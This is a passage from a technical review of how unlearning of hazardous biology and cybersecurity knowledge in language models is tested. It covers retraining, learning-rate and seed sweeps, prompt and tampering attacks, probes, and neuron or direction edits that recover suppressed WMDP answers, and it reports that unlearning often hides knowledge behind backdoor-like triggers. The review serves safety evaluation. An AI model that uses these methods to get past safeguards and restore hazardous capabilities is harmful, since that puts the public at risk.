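recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in its original training, counting only unlearning runs that reduced its retain-set accuracy by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On the historical dates, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years even when RMU was strong enough to lower retain-set accuracy to 25%.

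The 88% recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65%, for example, a model that guessed every answer would score about 25%, for a recovery rate of 38%, so the scale would run from about 38% to 100%. A model with 88% recovery would score 57.2%. After correction for guessing, it would answer about 80% as many questions from knowledge as the original, which is still a clear failure to remove the knowledge.

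They also ran a control that most relearning tests lack. They retrained a model that had never seen the invented birthdays on T, and its best score on V was 31.2%. That is close to what we should expect from a model that doesn't know the answers, since picking the best of several runs raises even a guesser's score above 25%. The result shows that retraining on T doesn't teach the answers in V, at least for birthdays. For WMDP, the case that T and V are independent rests on the filter and a manual check of the closest remaining pairs.

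The results for the birthdays differed from those for the other datasets. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, and only RMU's was high. The model had learned the birthdays in a short finetuning run, which is also how models learn about TOFU's invented authors. A method that passes a test on invented facts may therefore fail one on facts from the original training, and TOFU may make unlearning look more durable than it is, though this evidence comes from only one dataset.

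An early version of the paper reached the opposite result because of a few flawed entries. A few invented people shared a name but had different birthdays, and retraining recovered the unlearned facts. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and retraining could no longer recover most of the information after two of the unlearning methods.

A low score on V is weaker evidence than a high one, because retraining on T might not expose V if unlearning had hidden each fact separately, in a different part of the network. To check how serious this problem is, the researchers built a model that still contained the facts after unlearning. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. They also trained it to keep other birthdays, which pushed it to hide particular people's birthdays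 rather than birthdays in general. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden facts from 35% to 83%. The test passed this check, but real unlearning might hide facts in ways that nobody has thought to build.

The design also works only for separate facts. Skills such as writing code don't divide into independent pieces, so they can't be split cleanly into T and V. Much of what makes a model dangerous may be skills like these.

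### Harmless text can be enough

Someone trying to recover hazardous knowledge may not have any of the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether public text would work instead. They unlearned WMDP material from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, then retrained the models on general paragraphs that a language model had written from public articles. They made sure the paragraphs didn't directly answer any test question.

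In one experiment, researchers removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 rate the models' written answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning. Unlearning with NPO lowered its average to 1, and retraining raised it to 5.08. When gradient ascent was used instead, the average fell to 1.67 and rose to 5.2 after retraining. The researchers used LoRA for the unlearning in these runs and found that this made the unlearning easier to undo.

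These ratings are harder to interpret than a multiple-choice score. GPT-4 judged the quality and relevance of each answer, so a model that went from gibberish to fluent, on-topic prose would gain points even if it had recovered no facts. Retraining easily restored the multiple-choice answers of a model unlearned with RMU, but Hu and colleagues couldn't get it to complete sentences about the forgotten material.

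A cleaner experiment by the same researchers suggests why retraining on related text brings knowledge back. They taught Llama-2-7B long lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", made it unlearn those lists until it never produced the pair, and then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" came back, although the retraining text never contained it. When the original lists had repeated the pair seven times, the model produced it in every test after 17 retraining steps. With three repetitions it did so in 23% of tests, and with one repetition it never did. Unlearning had made both names improbable but had left the link between them, so retraining the model on "Anthony" also made "Mark" more likely.

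*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that similarity in topic between the retraining text and the forget set plays a limited role in bringing knowledge back, and that similarity in sentence structure matters more. If so, an evaluator who picks text by topic alone may be running a weaker test than intended.

### Can retraining stand in for prompts nobody has tried?

Testing a model with prompts shows only what those prompts achieved, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether retraining could give a cautious estimate of what an untried prompt might do. If so, retraining would be a useful test even for models that the public can reach only through a chat window.

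They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight stages of each. With one publicly released model added, that made 65. They attacked every model with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, meaning changes to its weights or activations. The retraining attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 examples. These are WMDP-Bio scores for the best stage of four of the methods:

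| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR (representation rerouting) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Retraining brought RR's score almost back to its level before unlearning, even though RR looks nearly perfect when tested with prompts alone. For six of the eight methods, a single training step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. TAR resisted retraining best, but Che and colleagues give it little credit because it had also lost much of its ability to write fluently.

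On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two retraining attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and retraining matched or beat it on 60 models. This pattern is useful, but it doesn't prove that retraining sets an upper limit on what prompts can recover. The models aren't 65 independent trials, because all of them descend from one Llama model and most are successive stages of the same eight training runs. The first row of the table is also a counterexample, since prompts raised the original model to 75% and tampering raised it only to 71%.

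When retraining is used to estimate what prompts can draw out of a model, it matters less whether the retraining taught the model some answers. That would make the estimate too high, which is acceptable in a cautious safety margin but not in a verdict that unlearning failed. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even surviving retraining is an incomplete standard for open models. Users who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources, and may never need to change the weights.

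### The same test, run five times

If a relearning test fails to bring the knowledge back, the evaluator may have trained the model badly. The clearest case is TAR, which trains a model against simulated retraining attacks so that real ones will fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and called it the first method to prove robust in the paper's tests. The developers had run 28 attacks, some lasting thousands of steps.

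Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of those attacks on the released TAR model with the developers' own code. They ran each attack five times, each with a different random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. The developers had reported WMDP-Bio scores near chance for two of the attacks and about 45% for the third. For each attack, the best of the five runs scored above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning.

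Other small changes also made recovery more consistent, such as switching from the developers' custom training program to a widely used one, or starting training more gently. Qi and colleagues found that the first few training steps on a TAR model change its weights enormously, which probably wrecks the model before it can recover anything. The original test had apparently counted these crashes as successful resistance. With a gentler start, the model recovered reliably, even when it trained only on the retain set.

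Researchers found knowledge left in an earlier version of TAR without retraining it. The model scored near chance on WMDP-Bio under the standard letter scoring but above 45% when they put the questions in its usual chat format and read its written answers.

As with repeated sampling, a single retraining attempt proves little. An attack that works in 30% of runs will fail five times in a row only about 17% of the time, and an attacker can run it as often as the budget allows and keep the best result. Evaluations should therefore report the best run, but TAR's headline figure was an average over all 28 attacks.

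Seeds also affect RepNoise (representation noising), which is meant to scramble a model's internal representation of harmful material. *Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, reports in its appendix that one seed withstood three passes through the attack data, while another failed after one pass at the same learning rate. That experiment and a recent comparison in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) both measured harmful answers rather than WMDP scores. In the comparison, RepNoise had harmfulness scores of 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91 on three seeds, where lower is better. It beat the rival method only on the first seed, which was the one used in the paper's main tables.

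Limited retraining tests are still common. *BLADE* (2026) checks its unlearning method with one pass through the forget set at one learning rate and one seed, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) also uses a single pass. *TamperBench* (2026) shows how much a mild test can overstate a safeguard's strength. After tuning, one safeguard cut a Qwen3-8B model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened attack, but the safeguards in that study largely failed against the full-strength attack.

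### Sweeping the learning rate

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at five learning rates, with three seeds for each. They counted the steps until the model passed 60% on WMDP-Bio and recorded its final accuracy. The table gives the averages at four of the rates, with final accuracy in brackets. An entry of 510 steps means the run ended without reaching 60%.

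| Method | Start | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 (60.7%) | 33 (63.5%) | 23 (62.1%) | 20 (67.1%) |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 510 (46.8%) | 40 (62.9%) | 30 (62.7%) | 33 (65.0%) |
| RMU | 25.9% | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| RR | 25.1% | 300 (59.5%) | 33 (60.9%) | 23 (61.0%) | 23 (64.3%) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 66 (63.8%) | 66 (61.8%) |
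| Gradient difference | 22.7% | 510 (44.4%) | 223 (57.4%) | 70 (61.6%) | 50 (62.4%) |
| NPO | 28.2% | 510 (50.6%) | 66 (61.3%) | 40 (61.6%) | 46 (63.1%) |
| NPO-SAM, a variant of NPO | 27.5% | 510 (45.6%) | 73 (60.5%) | 43 (62.6%) | 63 (65.1%) |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 33.7% | 510 (49.9%) | 63 (60.7%) | 40 (62.9%) | 30 (61.8%) |
| No unlearning (Llama-3.1-8B) | 48.2% | 93 (60.7%) | 30 (65.1%) | 20 (62.9%) | 10 (60.9%) |

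An evaluator who tried only the lowest learning rate would have concluded that seven of the nine methods resist retraining. At that rate, TAR's score changed by less than two percentage points in 510 steps. At ten times that rate, it passed 60% after 66 steps, and the other eight methods failed at about the same point or sooner, so none of the nine resisted retraining at every rate tested.

The model in the last row, which had never unlearned anything, also rose above 60%, from 48.2%. So the training did more than restore lost knowledge. It may have taught the model new facts or made it better at this kind of question. The table is strong evidence that none of the methods keeps a model's score low against someone willing to retrain it, which is what matters for a claim about open weights. Deeb and Roger's result is stronger evidence that the original knowledge was still there.

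The same row gives a rough measure of how much extra retraining unlearning makes necessary. The unlearned models started much lower, and at a learning rate of 0.00001 they needed between 23 and 70 steps to pass 60%, compared with 20 for the model without unlearning. A model whose developers had filtered its training data resisted retraining for longer, which fits the view in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) that filtering withstands retraining better than later unlearning does.

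A model can also fail to regain the knowledge because its general abilities have collapsed. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), an RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B regained 27 percentage points after retraining, while models with collapsed abilities regained little. A tester who looked only at recovery would rank those damaged models as the most secure.

Rosati and colleagues later built a safeguard, SpecDef, that shows even more directly why failed retraining doesn't prove removal. It enlarges some of the numbers inside the network by a huge factor and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model computes the same answers but training becomes unstable. When they applied SpecDef to the ELM model with a factor of 10,000, every retraining run at all five learning rates broke down within about 10 steps, and final accuracy was between 17% and 20%. Without SpecDef, the same model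 had passed 60% at every rate. SpecDef had removed no knowledge, yet it turned a clear failure on the relearning test into a clear pass. They also proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it, but must then train a larger model.

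## What does looking inside the model add?

Questioning a model and retraining it both test it from the outside, and SpecDef showed that a model can pass such a test with all its knowledge intact. Researchers therefore also inspect activations and weights to see whether the model still computes the fact that unlearning was meant to remove, without revealing it in its answers.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, who devised leak@k, prove that this is possible in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning* (2026). The last step of a language model turns its final activations R into a score for every token, V = WR + b, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as scores of 7, 6 and 5. So if moving R in some direction v adds about the same amount to every token's score,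 the output hardly changes. Suppose the model encodes the sensitive answer S along that direction. Under simplifying assumptions about noise, the proof gives two bounds:

information about S in the activations ≥ ½ · log(1 + N/τ²)

information about S in the output ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

Here μ is how far the answer shifts the activations along v, N measures the spread of μ, τ² is the variance of the noise, and ε measures how unevenly the shift changes the token scores. The first bound doesn't contain ε, so unlearning can reduce ε to zero and stop the output from revealing the answer without changing the information about it in the activations. Finding out whether real methods do this takes experiments.

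### A network small enough to read

Nobody can read a fact off the weights of a model with billions of parameters. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead studies networks with two layers. Each network receives a list of true-or-false inputs and must report whether any of several groups of inputs, called clauses, is entirely true. Each clause stands in for a piece of knowledge. After training, the researchers can see each clause in the first layer, where some neurons (the network's basic computing units) detect it and others cancel false alarms.

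The researchers erased a clause until the network never detected it but still detected the others. They did this in three ways: gradient ascent, the task-vector method and distillation. The task-vector method trains a copy to be better at the clause, then subtracts that change from the original weights. Distillation trains a fresh network to imitate the old one, using only data without the clause. They then compared the weights with the originals and retrained the networks. In the table, a distance of 0 means that the detecting neurons encode the clause just as before, and 1 means that the old and new encodings are unrelated.

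| Method | Distance from original encoding | Median rounds to relearn from the clause itself | Share that relearned from other clauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | 0% |

Gradient ascent and the task-vector method only suppressed the clause. It remained almost unchanged in the weights, although the network no longer responded to it.

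The table also helps interpret the relearning tests. Every network relearned the clause when retrained on examples of it, including the distilled network, which had never been trained on one, though it took longer. This kind of retraining therefore can't distinguish removal from suppression. Retraining only on other clauses can, and here only the networks that still encoded the clause recovered it that way. When Kodama and colleagues tracked the weights during retraining after task-vector erasure, more than 90% of the movement ran along the line the erasure had taken. Random drift would average roughly 30% to 40% with only four to eight inputs per clause, so retraining was largely undoing the edit.

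It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. Unlike a fact about virology, a clause is precisely defined and has a known location in the network. A two-layer network also has few places where information could go undetected.

### Reading the middle layers of a large model

In a large model, researchers have to use indirect instruments. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer. With h_ℓ for the activations at layer ℓ and W_U for the matrix that the model uses to score tokens, it computes

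scores at layer ℓ = W_U · h_ℓ

The lens shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at a given layer. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to compare edits at different depths. After an edit at layer 30, near the output, recall of the forget set stayed close to its level before unlearning. After edits at layers 9 and 16, recall fell to about 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi.

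The paper goes too far in taking the second result as confirmation that the knowledge is gone. The lens can read information only if it is already in the format that the last layer uses, so a low reading may mean that the model holds the fact in another format. High readings are also inconclusive because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the lens is correlational, and a token may show up in a middle layer without playing any part in the model's computation.

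Training a probe lets it read knowledge stored in more formats. Reisizadeh and colleagues gave each layer a decoder, initialized from the model's own final step, then trained it to answer 80% of the forget-set questions and tested it on the other 20%. On WMDP-Bio, a judge model scored the answers from models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO at almost zero, yet the probes recovered substantial content from those models' hidden layers. RMU leaked more than NPO and SimNPO, although Li and colleagues' simple classifiers had found almost nothing after RMU unlearning. In one example from a benchmark of news articles, the NPO model dated a party to 2004, while a probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005.

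A probe is itself a trained model, so it can learn the answers from its labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) compares probes to "craftspeople" rather than thermometers, because a probe's result depends on its own capacity to learn as well as on the representations it reads. For a model like Zephyr-7B, a decoder of this kind has a large capacity, with about 131 million adjustable numbers. Testing it on held-out questions keeps it from scoring well just by memorizing the training answers. On TOFU, however, a random split would leave about 16 of each author's 20 questions in the training part, and their answers may reveal some of the other four.

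Two controls address this worry. The 2019 paper proposes a control task, in which the experimenter replaces the real answers with random ones and trains the same probe again. Any success on the random answers comes from the probe itself, so the gap between its performance on the real and random tasks measures what the activations contributed. The other control is to run the same probe on a reference model.

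The second control can reverse the verdict, as *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) shows with image classifiers. The researchers unlearned one of ten classes of picture and then trained probes to recognise it. For an unlearning method called SCRUB, the probe identified 46.0% of the pictures in the forgotten class, far above the 10% expected from guessing. But a probe trained on a model that had been retrained without the class gave a similar figure, so the 46.0% does not show that SCRUB failed to remove the class. Evidently, a probe can learn much of the class by itself from general visual features.

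In their main results, Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the probes with the models' own output and with the original model, but not with a reference model or a control task. The gap between probe and output is therefore good evidence that the output understates what someone could decode from the activations, but weaker evidence about how much of that came from the forget set. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which also treats a baseline as necessary, reports that gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and a fourth method changed a model's output but not the internal signature of having memorised a text. That signature does not by itself show that the text can be recovered.

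Probes lose their value as tests if developers train models against them. Reisizadeh and colleagues built an unlearning method, PARS, that reduces what their probes can extract. On TOFU, 13.0% of answers still conveyed the truth after PARS, compared with 18.6% after NPO, but a short retraining brought both to 20.4%. PARS held up better than NPO on the news benchmark, but a low probe reading on a model trained this way would still be weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

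### Twenty-three models unlearned on cybersecurity

Another approach is to use parts that the model already has, which need no training and so can't learn answers from labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this with single neurons. Their study came out of Anthropic's Fellows Program on 23 November 2026. For each token, a language model keeps a running list of numbers that every layer adds to. Neuron i adds

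a_i(text) · w_i

where the activation a_i depends on the text and the vector w_i never changes. A researcher can therefore describe a neuron by what it writes, meaning the words that w_i makes more likely, as well as by what sets it off.

The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" both when the question is about a password-cracking tool with "John" in its name and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. If hazardous and harmless facts share neurons like this, an unlearning method can't delete the hazardous facts without some risk to the harmless ones.

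Shone and Dunlap took public models unlearned on the cybersecurity part of WMDP and compared them neuron by neuron with the original model. They conclude that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures. The study covered 23 unlearned models and 1,987 questions. Some of the models scored close to 25% when asked to pick a letter. But when scored on the text of the answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

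The study proposes two mechanisms. In the first, unlearning creates something like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Cybersecurity text activates it, which disrupts the computation that follows. According to 凤凰网, the methods that look most successful under letter scoring work this way. In the second, the answer seems to form in the middle layers, and the model blocks it just before the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR use this second mechanism. They greatly raise the activity of neurons that fire on all kinds of text, which drowns out the answer.

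To test these explanations, the researchers tried to reverse the damage. In several models, they restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. In models unlearned with two other methods, unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. Removing that shift raised the share of questions on which the correct text ranked first from less than half to more than 70%.

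### Could the wording explain the ranking?

The result for the 14 models has a weak point. A correct answer may come first just because it is the most natural-sounding of the four, and the study counted only questions that the model had got right before unlearning, which will include many of that kind. Let f be the share of those questions on which the correct text wins by its wording. A model with no cybersecurity knowledge left, but with a normal sense of English, would get all of those right and a quarter of the rest:

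f + (1 − f)/4

This exceeds one half when f exceeds one third. So if wording determines the answer to slightly more than a third of the counted questions, a model that had forgotten everything would also put the correct text first on "most" of them.

An evaluator can measure f by hiding the question and having the model rank the four answers alone. If the model still ranks the right answer first, it did not need the question to choose it. Comparison with a reference model would be better, because it also accounts for sensible guesses from harmless knowledge. 凤凰网 reports neither figure. The comparison is feasible for facts that the experimenter has taught the model, as *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) shows. In that study, some unlearned models matched a retrained model on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings of the forgotten facts, they differed from the level of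 a model that never learned them by 2.82 nats on average, a factor of about 17 in probability, which revealed leftover knowledge.

The reversal experiments are better evidence than the count of 14, because the wording of the answers was the same before and after. But copying neurons back from the original model also restores some of its information, which could in principle include the answers. A few dozen neurons probably can't hold many answers. For 15 of the 18 facts in the companion study, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to delete a single fact.

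Removing a common direction avoids this worry almost entirely. The edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply the right answer to any particular one. If the number of correct answers still rises, the information needed to pick them out must already have been in the model. The remaining check is to confirm that removing a random direction of the same size has no effect, and 凤凰网 mentions no such comparison.

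### The same edit, with controls

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) had already reported a similar weakness in RMU. It describes how the method adds a lot of "junk" to the model's running list of numbers whenever the text looks hazardous. Removing the junk restored most of the model's coherence and a significant part, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge.

In August 2026 an independent researcher asked whether tests like this can reliably detect suppression, and added the missing controls. The researcher tested six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned on WMDP-Bio by a different method. The original model scored 73.2%. One test edited the activations to remove a direction linked to the forget set. Another briefly retrained the model on school mathematics, which contains no biology for the model to relearn.

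| Method | After unlearning | Direction removed | Retrained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 69.5% |
| ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 57.8% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 49.3% |
| IDK-AP, which trains the model to say it doesn't know | 34.9% | 42.1% | 40.4% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | no clear change | 54.1% |
| NPO-ILU, a variant of NPO | 27.2% | no clear change | 44.3% |

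Removing random directions, or a control direction built in the same way, produced no significant recovery, which rules out that any disturbance would have raised the score. MMLU scores stayed flat when the researcher removed the real direction. For NPO and IDK-AP, the researcher tried 16 settings and kept the best, but that selection would add only about two percentage points to the score of a model that was guessing.

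In the last two rows, removing a direction revealed no remaining knowledge in either model, yet both improved after retraining. An evaluator who relied on the first test alone might have reported that the knowledge was gone. The retraining result for gradient difference is doubtful, though, because MMLU rose from 24.9% to 54.7% at the same time. Retraining on mathematics had probably repaired a broken model in general.

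A third test checked whether unlearning just makes the model refuse. Earlier work had traced refusal to a single direction in the activations. The researcher looked for this direction in all six models and found a clean one only in ILU-RMU. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but the WMDP-Bio score didn't recover, and the data ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. In that model, at least, refusal and the suppression of biology knowledge have separate mechanisms.

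The researcher also read the models' written reasoning for a small sample of answers that had changed from wrong to right after the edit. The reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In the rest, it contradicted the chosen letter, made no sense or failed to support the choice. Among answers that had been right all along, the figures were 63% and 60%, so unlearning rather than the edit caused much of the incoherence. NPO's score more than doubled when the researcher removed the direction, but the model wrote gibberish whatever the input.

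## Has the model lost the knowledge, or the ability to answer?

A near-chance score can also come from a broken model, like the NPO model that wrote gibberish whatever the input. Collateral damage, meaning harm to knowledge or skills the model was meant to keep, leads to false success. It lowers the score on hazardous knowledge, and attacks then fail to raise that score because the model can no longer answer anything on the subject.

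Papers from November 2026 still rely on MMLU to check for such damage, including *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) and Zhang, Zhong and colleagues' paper on a hallucination-guided method. But few MMLU questions are close to the forget set. If 5% of them are, and a model's accuracy on those drops from 70% to the 25% expected from blind guessing, its overall score falls by only 2.25 points.

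### Safe questions close to the hazardous ones

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, built an extended benchmark, WMDP++, to catch this kind of damage. They used the language model GPT-5.2 to pick 25 topics each from the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions. GPT-5.2 then wrote four safe questions per topic in WMDP's style and format, 100 per domain.

They also ran three prompt attacks on every unlearned model and recorded the highest score. One attack uses the weights to search for a prefix that makes the model's activations resemble the original model's. The other two don't need the weights. One puts an invented conversation before the question, and the other builds up to the question over several turns. They dropped a fourth attack because it leaked answers.

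The five unlearning methods were RMU, NPO, SimNPO, ELM and OrthoGrad, which strips from each unlearning step the part that would interfere with the retain set. All scoring was by letter. These are the biology results:

| Biology | WMDP, plain | WMDP, best attack | MMLU | School and college biology | Safe related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 74.7% | 100% |
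| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 37.9% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 66.3% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 54.2% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 41.9% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 62.1% | 38% |
| Zephyr-7B, base | 65.9% | – | 58.7% | 72.0% | 98% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 47% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 52.8% | 46.3% | 28% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 42.3% | 37.4% | 26% |
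| SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 47.4% | 60.1% | 67% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 57.7% | 36% |

And these are the results for cybersecurity:

| Cybersecurity | WMDP, plain | WMDP, best attack | MMLU | Safe related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 44.4% | – | 60.1% | 97% |
| RMU | 26.6% | 26.6% | 23.0% | 25% |
| ELM | 30.2% | 32.8% | 53.9% | 38% |
| NPO | 36.2% | 41.7% | 49.0% | 77% |
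| SimNPO | 27.6% | 38.7% | 37.1% | 35% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.6% | 40.0% | 41.1% | 57% |
| Zephyr-7B, base | 41.8% | – | 58.7% | 96% |
| RMU | 30.4% | 31.8% | 57.6% | 46% |
| ELM | 29.3% | 34.9% | 52.8% | 35% |
| NPO | 32.5% | 36.8% | 42.3% | 56% |
| SimNPO | 34.0% | 33.5% | 47.4% | 62% |
| OrthoGrad | 25.0% | 34.5% | 44.1% | 30% |

The attack column leaves out the plain score, which is why SimNPO on Zephyr seems to do better under attack than without one.

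### Why one model resisted every attack

On plain biology questions, Llama-3-8B scores 24.98% after unlearning with RMU and 26.08% after SimNPO, too close to tell the two methods apart. Under attack, the RMU model scores 28.12% and the SimNPO model 60.09%. Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU "maintains robust erasure" and that SimNPO doesn't.

The conclusion about SimNPO is right, since adding a prefix brought back most of what the model had supposedly forgotten. The conclusion about RMU doesn't follow, because an attack can fail either when the hazardous knowledge is gone or when the model can't answer biology questions of any kind. The same RMU model scored 26% on the safe questions, where guessing would score 25%, and it lost 20 points on MMLU. Its score on the safe questions shows that it can't answer biology questions, whether or not the hazardous knowledge is gone.

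The cybersecurity version is more damaged, with an MMLU score of 23%. By this measure, it has lost everything from law to elementary mathematics. It also scored exactly 26.57% on plain WMDP questions and under both of the attacks that don't use the weights, and the SimNPO model got the same score under those two attacks. That is 528 right answers out of 1,987 each time, although scores from random guessing would typically differ by 20 questions or more. Most likely, both models gave the same letter to every question. If so, their scores under attack measure how often that letter is correct.

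An evaluator can detect this habit by shuffling the options. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested ten four-option questions with the options in all 24 possible orders. A model that always picked the same letter would score exactly 25% across all the orders. The model in that study scored 94.6% before unlearning and 47.5% after, so its answers still depended partly on the content of the options.

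Diamant and colleagues tuned RMU for Llama themselves, aiming for a sharp fall on WMDP with little loss on MMLU. Che and colleagues had better results, reporting only minimal MMLU losses for RMU and seven other methods on a Llama-3-8B model, according to *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025). The damage may therefore come from Diamant and colleagues' settings rather than from RMU itself, but so may the apparent resistance to attack.

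The Zephyr-7B test used the RMU model released by the method's inventors. Its MMLU score fell by about one point and its score on school and college biology by about three, which would pass most evaluations. The model still works well in general, but its score on safe questions related to the forget set fell from 98% to 47%.

Correcting for guessing puts these scores on one scale. The share of a model's original knowledge that survives is

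(score after − 25%) / (score before − 25%)

For Zephyr with RMU, the share kept was 97% on MMLU, 30% on the safe biology questions and 16% on WMDP-Bio. Across all ten unlearned biology models, the share kept on the safe questions was at most 14 percentage points higher than the share kept on the hazardous ones. By this measure, none of the methods removed hazardous biology knowledge with much precision.

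### Bringing back the safe answers

One set of results in WMDP++ suggests that a model that gets safe questions wrong may still know the answers. Diamant and colleagues put solved questions in front of each test question. Zephyr with ELM scored 28% on the safe biology questions without examples, 93% with other safe questions as examples, and 77% with WMDP questions as examples. It had kept nearly all of the safe knowledge but could not use it when tested without examples.

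The model's hazardous score also rose, from 26.6% to 55.8%, when the examples came from school and college biology. Such examples are unlikely to supply the answers to WMDP questions. After correction for guessing, this was a rise from 4% to 75% of the model's original hazardous knowledge.

For the other four methods, examples didn't raise scores and often lowered them. On the safe questions, Zephyr with SimNPO fell from 67% to 25%, and Llama with RMU stayed at 25%. Because the examples didn't recover safe knowledge from these models either, the models' flat scores on the hazardous questions are weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge was removed.

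### How good are the safe questions?

The base models scored 96% to 100% on the safe questions, but 42% to 69% on WMDP. GPT-5.2 had instructions to write the safe questions at PhD level, so a perfect score from an eight-billion-parameter model suggests that they are easier than intended or that the wording of the options gives answers away. The near-perfect starting scores also make the two sets hard to compare, because a model may lose difficult facts before easy ones. Even so, Llama scored 26% on these easy questions after RMU, which shows that it has trouble with more than specialist facts.

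A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but the team relied on three language models, including GPT-5.2 itself, to check the biology questions. Some biology questions may be wrong, or may depend on material that unlearning was supposed to remove. Such overlap is more likely because the forget set consists of ordinary research papers, which contain a lot of harmless biology. Even a true reference model might lose a few points on these questions, and nobody has measured how many. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, which is small compared with the 51-point fall.

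Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found the same hole in the same Zephyr model without using multiple choice. They built 105 safe questions from keywords in the forget set, and a language model graded the written answers from 1 to 10. After unlearning, the average grade fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 45.7% of the answers got the lowest grade. For example, the unlearned model couldn't give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

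They also trained a second model to search for questions that the unlearned model would fail, and 98.7% of its answers to those questions got the lowest grade. The team kept only questions that had already produced the worst possible answer, so this figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary use.

RippleBench reports milder effects. Rinberg and colleagues generated 352,961 questions from Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from the topics of WMDP-Bio. All eight unlearning methods they tried reduced accuracy most near the target. For nearly all of them, accuracy recovered with distance, but TAR and gradient difference caused lasting damage across the whole range. Even on the closest articles, the models did much better than on WMDP-Bio itself. Unlike RippleBench's questions, those in WMDP++ imitate WMDP's technical style, so unlearned models may be reacting partly to how specialised a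 question looks.

### When a score is too close to chance

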